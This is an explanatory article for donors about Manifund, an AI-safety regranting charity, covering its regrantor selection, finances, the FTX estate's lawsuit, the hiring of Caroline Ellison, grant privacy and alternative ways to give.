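Some donors ask why they should trust part-time volunteers over foundations with full-time staff. Manifund replies that a person's first $100,000 of grants will often be better than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few good opportunities that others have missed. It also argues that adding regrantors is easier than expanding a foundation, and that regranting trains new grantmakers. Lajara, a donor who preferred regranting to funds run by committees, reasoned that nobody knows with much confidence what works in AI safety. Lajara planned to choose a regrantor every three or four months, based on the regrantors' recent grants.

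Manifund's argument is strongest for small grants like Long's, but much of the money has gone to larger grants. In 2023 Apollo received $335,000, the training programme MATS received $150,000 from one regrantor, and a group of MATS trainees received $400,000 for computing and other costs. Together these come to nearly half of the roughly $1.9 million that regrantors gave that year. A professional grantmaker could easily have found all three. Regrantors aren't always the first to fund a project either. Austin Chen recalled in a note to Richardson's review that several of them thought Timaeus and Apollo were obviously good, but each waited for someone else to pay.

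Reliance on personal contacts is harder to separate from the programme's strengths. Hubinger could judge Hoogland's project quickly because they had worked together, but a stranger with an equally good idea would have had a worse chance. When Manifund announced the programme in 2023, a commenter pointed out that regrantors with similar networks would find similar projects, and that no regrantors seemed to come from Africa or Latin America. Abramovitch replied that he lived in Latin America and that this had almost no effect on what he funded. Manifund's staff largely accepted the criticism, calling the first group extremely centred on the United States and the San Francisco Bay Area, and invited people from elsewhere to apply.

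Manifund added geographic coverage to its selection criteria in 2025, but its wish list for 2026 still draws heavily on people it already knows. At least 15 people on the list had been regrantors before, and another four had received early grants. The heading for interesting networks has only one name under it, a student on leave from college to work at an AI safety organisation in the Bay Area, and Manifund acknowledges that the list "could use more of this".

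The sharpest dispute in 2023 was over the regranting budgets of $50,000 each that Manifund gave to two of the people running the site, Chen and Rachel Weinberg. Weinberg was its only full-time developer and had married Chen the month before. An anonymous commenter on the launch announcement asked whether this was favouritism, since Weinberg was young and had no record as a grantmaker. Chen answered that they both needed to use the site as real regrantors to improve it, and that the main donor had known in advance. Another commenter replied that $10,000 would have been enough for that.

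Weinberg agreed that the arrangement looked bad and said she had at first refused the budget. She defended the decision by saying that making grants herself had led her to fix many small problems with the site, and that the money would otherwise have stayed in the bank. The grants have turned out well. Weinberg was one of the four regrantors who funded Timaeus, and Chen used part of his budget for Neuronpedia. But good results do not settle the complaint about how Manifund chose its regrantors. The anonymous commenter had asked whether it was simply picking people it knew and liked, and another commenter thought it was a mistake for the team to choose its own members.

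## Risks of relying on Manifund, and other ways to give

Donated money can sit in a Manifund account for months before it reaches a researcher. It belongs to the charity during that time, so donors and researchers depend on Manifund staying solvent and keeping accurate books.

### Who holds the money

In autumn 2026, Austin Chen estimated that Manifund held $6–8 million, depending on how the money is counted. Most of it was in donors' accounts or set aside for projects such as the Frame fellowship. Chen put Manifund's net unrestricted assets, the money it can spend as it likes, at about $400,000. He expected this to last three to six months, mainly because of the cost of running Mox, the shared workspace.

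By these figures, Manifund was losing between $67,000 and $133,000 a month. Chen also estimated that it moved about $10 million in a year. If Manifund collected its 5% operations fee on all of that, it would earn $500,000, or about $42,000 a month. Fee income falls when donations fall, so Manifund could run short of money quickly if donors lost confidence in it. Chen later mentioned $813,000 of funding for Mox, which should help Manifund's finances somewhat.

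Manifund has a public finances page where donors can look for newer figures. Its 2024 tax return is too old to confirm Chen's estimate.

Accurate books matter because Manifund has pooled the money it holds. In the early internal notes from Manifold for Charity, the writer explains that Manifund had "one big pot" and used a table of transactions to track what belonged where. The writer thought this basically worked but would need refining if Manifund took on more funds that shouldn't mix. The writer was also wary of "having millions of dollars controlled by my 21 year old self" and by Chen, who liked to move fast. Pooling money is harmless as long as the table is right, but an error could lead Manifund to approve grants with money it doesn't have.

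The table did contain mistakes. In 2026 a new employee built a tool to reconcile Manifund's records, and it found several wrongly recorded transactions "in the 5-6 figures" (Chen and Carol, 2026, *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund*). Chen cited this as evidence of the employee's skill, but it also means that errors of at least $10,000 had gone unnoticed. Manifund is now better at catching them. It is unclear whether it still mixes donors' money with its own.

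### The FTX estate's lawsuit

FTX's bankruptcy estate wants money back from Manifund. In March 2022, Manifold applied to FTX's Future Fund for a $500,000 grant to let successful traders on its prediction market choose which charities would receive donations. Chen, writing as akrolsmir, says Manifold set up the charity because of this grant.

The programme ran for about two years and gave away most of the money. According to Chen, the largest amounts were about $61,000 to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities; $38,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety among other causes; and $27,000 to the research group Rethink Priorities. Manifund offered to return what was left, but the litigation was still going on in autumn 2026, and Chen thought it could continue for months.

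The estate first sued Manifold Markets, the company, for $508,000 in 2024. *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026) reports that the estate added the charity to the suit in July 2025 and now demands "no less than $1,508,000". The extra $1 million may relate to a separate investment in the company. In 2022, a Future Fund regrantor offered to invest $250,000 in Manifold Markets, and another $750,000 if the company raised the same amount elsewhere. If the estate is also trying to recover that investment, the charity has a good argument that the company should repay it.

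The estate has brought a similar case against Goodly, another charity, over two payments totalling $685,000. According to the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order on Motion to Dismiss*, the estate argues that the payments were fraudulent transfers or, failing that, unjustly enriched Goodly. A recipient can lose such a case without having done anything wrong. If a company gives money away when it cannot pay its debts, its creditors can often recover the gift because the company got nothing of similar value in return.

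Courts often don't hold a recipient liable for money it merely passed along without controlling. That defence would be awkward for Manifund to use, because its donors can deduct their gifts only if it controls the money it receives.

Other recipients of FTX money have settled on very different terms. By Chen's account, Lightcone Infrastructure received about $4.2 million from the Future Fund and returned about $1.7 million, and may have paid another $600,000 in legal fees. Oliver Habryka noted from the court filings that Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed several other organisations, agreed to repay all $22.5 million it had received in 2022. On the $500,000 grant alone, similar terms would cost Manifund between about $200,000 and $500,000, plus legal fees. The upper figure is more than Manifund's total unrestricted assets, and the estate's full demand is nearly four times those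 assets.

No court has ruled on whether the estate could then take money from donors' Manifund accounts. In general, a charity's creditors can reach money that the charity is free to spend, while gifts with legally binding restrictions are harder to reach. A donor's recommendation on Manifund is not binding, which helps with the deduction but weakens any claim that creditors can't take the balance. In one precedent, the National Heritage Foundation, a charity that held donor-advised funds, went bankrupt in 2009 after losing a lawsuit, and its donors lost their accounts. Money that people gave specifically for a programme such as Frame may be safer, depending on the written terms.

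Effective Ventures avoided this problem by finding the money elsewhere, and promised not to use new donations for the settlement. Chen was considering a large personal donation to help resolve Manifund's case. He and his wife had about $1.6 million in liquid assets, only slightly more than the estate is demanding. Manifund has never received a grant from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field.

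One of Manifund's directors has also had a dispute with the estate. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who used to work on FTX's charitable giving, wanted $650,000 of his bonus to go to Manifold for Charity. The estate objected, and he accused it of a "vendetta", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Fights to Give Bonus to Effective Altruist Group* (2025). He won in January 2026, but by then the money was due to go to a different non-profit, 1Day Sooner, and the estate appealed, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026). Manifund therefore seems to have missed out on a donation larger than its unrestricted assets.

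Donors can reduce their risk by not leaving money in an account for long, but paying in money for one particular researcher could count as earmarking. A regrantor's budget is at greater risk than most balances because it can take over a year to spend.

### The hiring of Caroline Ellison

Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda Research, was the employee who built the reconciliation tool. Alameda was FTX's sister trading firm, and it spent billions of dollars of FTX customers' deposits. Ellison pleaded guilty to fraud and received a two-year prison sentence. She left custody in January 2026, according to Piancey.

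Ellison began a work trial at Manifund on July 13, 2026 and joined full-time on August 10. She wrote for its newsletter and helped its users under the name "Carol" until Chen announced her identity on September 11. She had not wanted a public announcement before she knew whether she would get the job. Chen apologised for the "minor deception" but still thought using the pseudonym was right, since famous people often work under one.

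In the announcement, Chen and Carol gave personal and practical reasons for the hire. Chen enjoyed Ellison's writing, felt indebted to the Future Fund and believed someone who had admitted her faults and served her sentence deserved another chance. He also argued that Manifund needed talented people and that Ellison's knowledge of finance had already been useful. He later clarified that his debt to the Future Fund explained only why he was willing to consider such an unpopular candidate, and that he hired her because of her interview and work trial.

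Many readers were not persuaded. Cate Hall called it "truly terrible judgment" that would hurt other organisations too. Another commenter, Electrace, thought most of Chen's reasons were personal and that anyone in the job should be able to build a reconciliation tool. Electrace also asked whether Manifund had advertised the position or considered anyone else.

The most consequential criticism came from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and other programmes for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, had led Effective Ventures US through the aftermath of FTX's collapse. Robinson believes in second chances but thought Ellison had moved much too quickly from prison to a job with influence over finances and philanthropy. CEA would not give a finance role to anyone with a recent conviction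 for financial fraud, even if there were no risk to its reputation. It stopped giving Manifund a platform at its programmes, including recruiting booths at events, "for the foreseeable future".

Chen called CEA's response "entirely reasonable" and apologised for making its work harder. But the day after the announcement, he had written on X that this "might be lights out for Manifund", as Toon (2026) reported in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*.

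The most important question for a donor is whether Ellison can approve or send payments, which neither she nor Chen specified in the announcement. She described her work as technical infrastructure, operations and customer support. Chen did not mention whether the board had agreed to hire her. Charities commonly require two people to approve a payment, but a very small team has difficulty separating duties properly. Chen counted about two full-time staff at Manifund, and wrote on X that he had been the only person behind it before Ellison arrived.

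Her record at Manifund so far is good, by Chen's account, and outsiders can inspect the code she writes. This doesn't settle Robinson's objection, which was about whether she had earned enough trust to take the job.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) still described Ellison as a member of Manifund's administrative staff on November 23. It is unclear how many donors have left because of her. Donors who object can stop giving or recommend grants from their remaining balance sooner, but they cannot take back past donations.

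### The privacy cost of a public grant

Manifund publishes grant proposals and evaluations, so applicants have to explain their plans in public, often including the salary they want, before they know whether they will get funding. This may put off researchers who don't want their current employer to know they are looking for funding, or whose research would be dangerous to describe in detail.

Chen thinks that almost nothing should be private, apart from information such as instructions for building bombs, and credits this attitude with much of Manifold's success. Writing as akrolsmir, he gave the example of posting Manifold's application to the Future Fund online. Ian Phillips saw it, got in touch and became the company's founding engineer. Openness also helps donors, who can read a regrantor's reasons and look up what happened to earlier grants. Chen acknowledged that he had compromised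 on openness when he let Ellison work under the name "Carol".

The law doesn't require this much openness. A charity's public tax return gives only totals for grants to individuals, without their names.

Privacy was also a problem when Manifund considered processing payments for EA Funds, the organisation that runs the Long-Term Future Fund. Manifold Markets' *Caleb Austin on Manifund processing EA Funds* notes that public grants would be "a pretty big change" for EA Funds' applicants. One suggestion was to keep EA Funds' application form and add information to Manifund only after a grant was made. Manifund has also reportedly suggested fees of up to 30% for private grants. At that rate, it would keep $3,000 of a $10,000 donation instead of the usual $500.

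### Comparing the alternatives

A donor who already knows which researcher they want to fund can send the money directly. The researcher gets all of it, usually within days, and nobody has to publish anything. The donor gives up the deduction and has no charity to check the project or recover misused money. If the payment is a true gift of more than $19,000 in 2026, the donor normally has to file a gift tax return, though few donors will owe gift tax.

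Donors with money in a donor-advised fund (DAF) cannot do this, but Chen has noted that they may need Manifund only until the project gets its own charitable status, after which the DAF can pay it directly.

The Long-Term Future Fund suits donors who care about AI safety but don't want to choose projects, because its managers decide which applicants receive grants from the pooled donations. Donors have less say than on Manifund, but the earmarking problem largely disappears. The fund is connected to the dispute over Ellison, because EA Funds is part of CEA. In *All of Austin's Comments + Replies*, a CEA staff member explained that CEA was leaving Effective Ventures to become a separate organisation, so a US donor should check which legal entity will receive the gift and issue the receipt.

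Ashgro is a fiscal sponsor that works with AI safety projects. Such a sponsor is a better fit for a team that expects to raise money several times than for one person who needs a single small grant. The project has to find a sponsor and agree on terms before donors can give, but it can then raise money without a public proposal for each grant. A charity again holds the money, so donors should ask the sponsor the same questions about its reserves and accounts.

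| | Deductible for US donors who itemise | Fee | Speed | Privacy | Donor's say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund | Yes, if it keeps discretion and control | Normally 5% | Often under a week for regrants | Public by default | Recommends a project or regrantor |
| Direct gift | No | None, apart from bank charges | Days | Private | Chooses the person and amount |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Yes, through a US charity | Ask EA Funds | Depends on its review of applications | More private than Manifund | Chooses the fund, not the grants |
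| Fiscal sponsor such as Ashgro | Yes, if it keeps discretion and control | Varies; 4–15% is typical of sponsors | Slow to set up, then faster | Depends on the sponsor | Recommends a sponsored project |

For a one-off grant of $10,000 to an individual, Manifund's main advantages over a conventional sponsor are that it is faster and requires no long-term commitment. A donor giving $200,000 or more has time to compare sponsors, and may reasonably accept a few weeks' delay to use one with larger reserves and no lawsuit.
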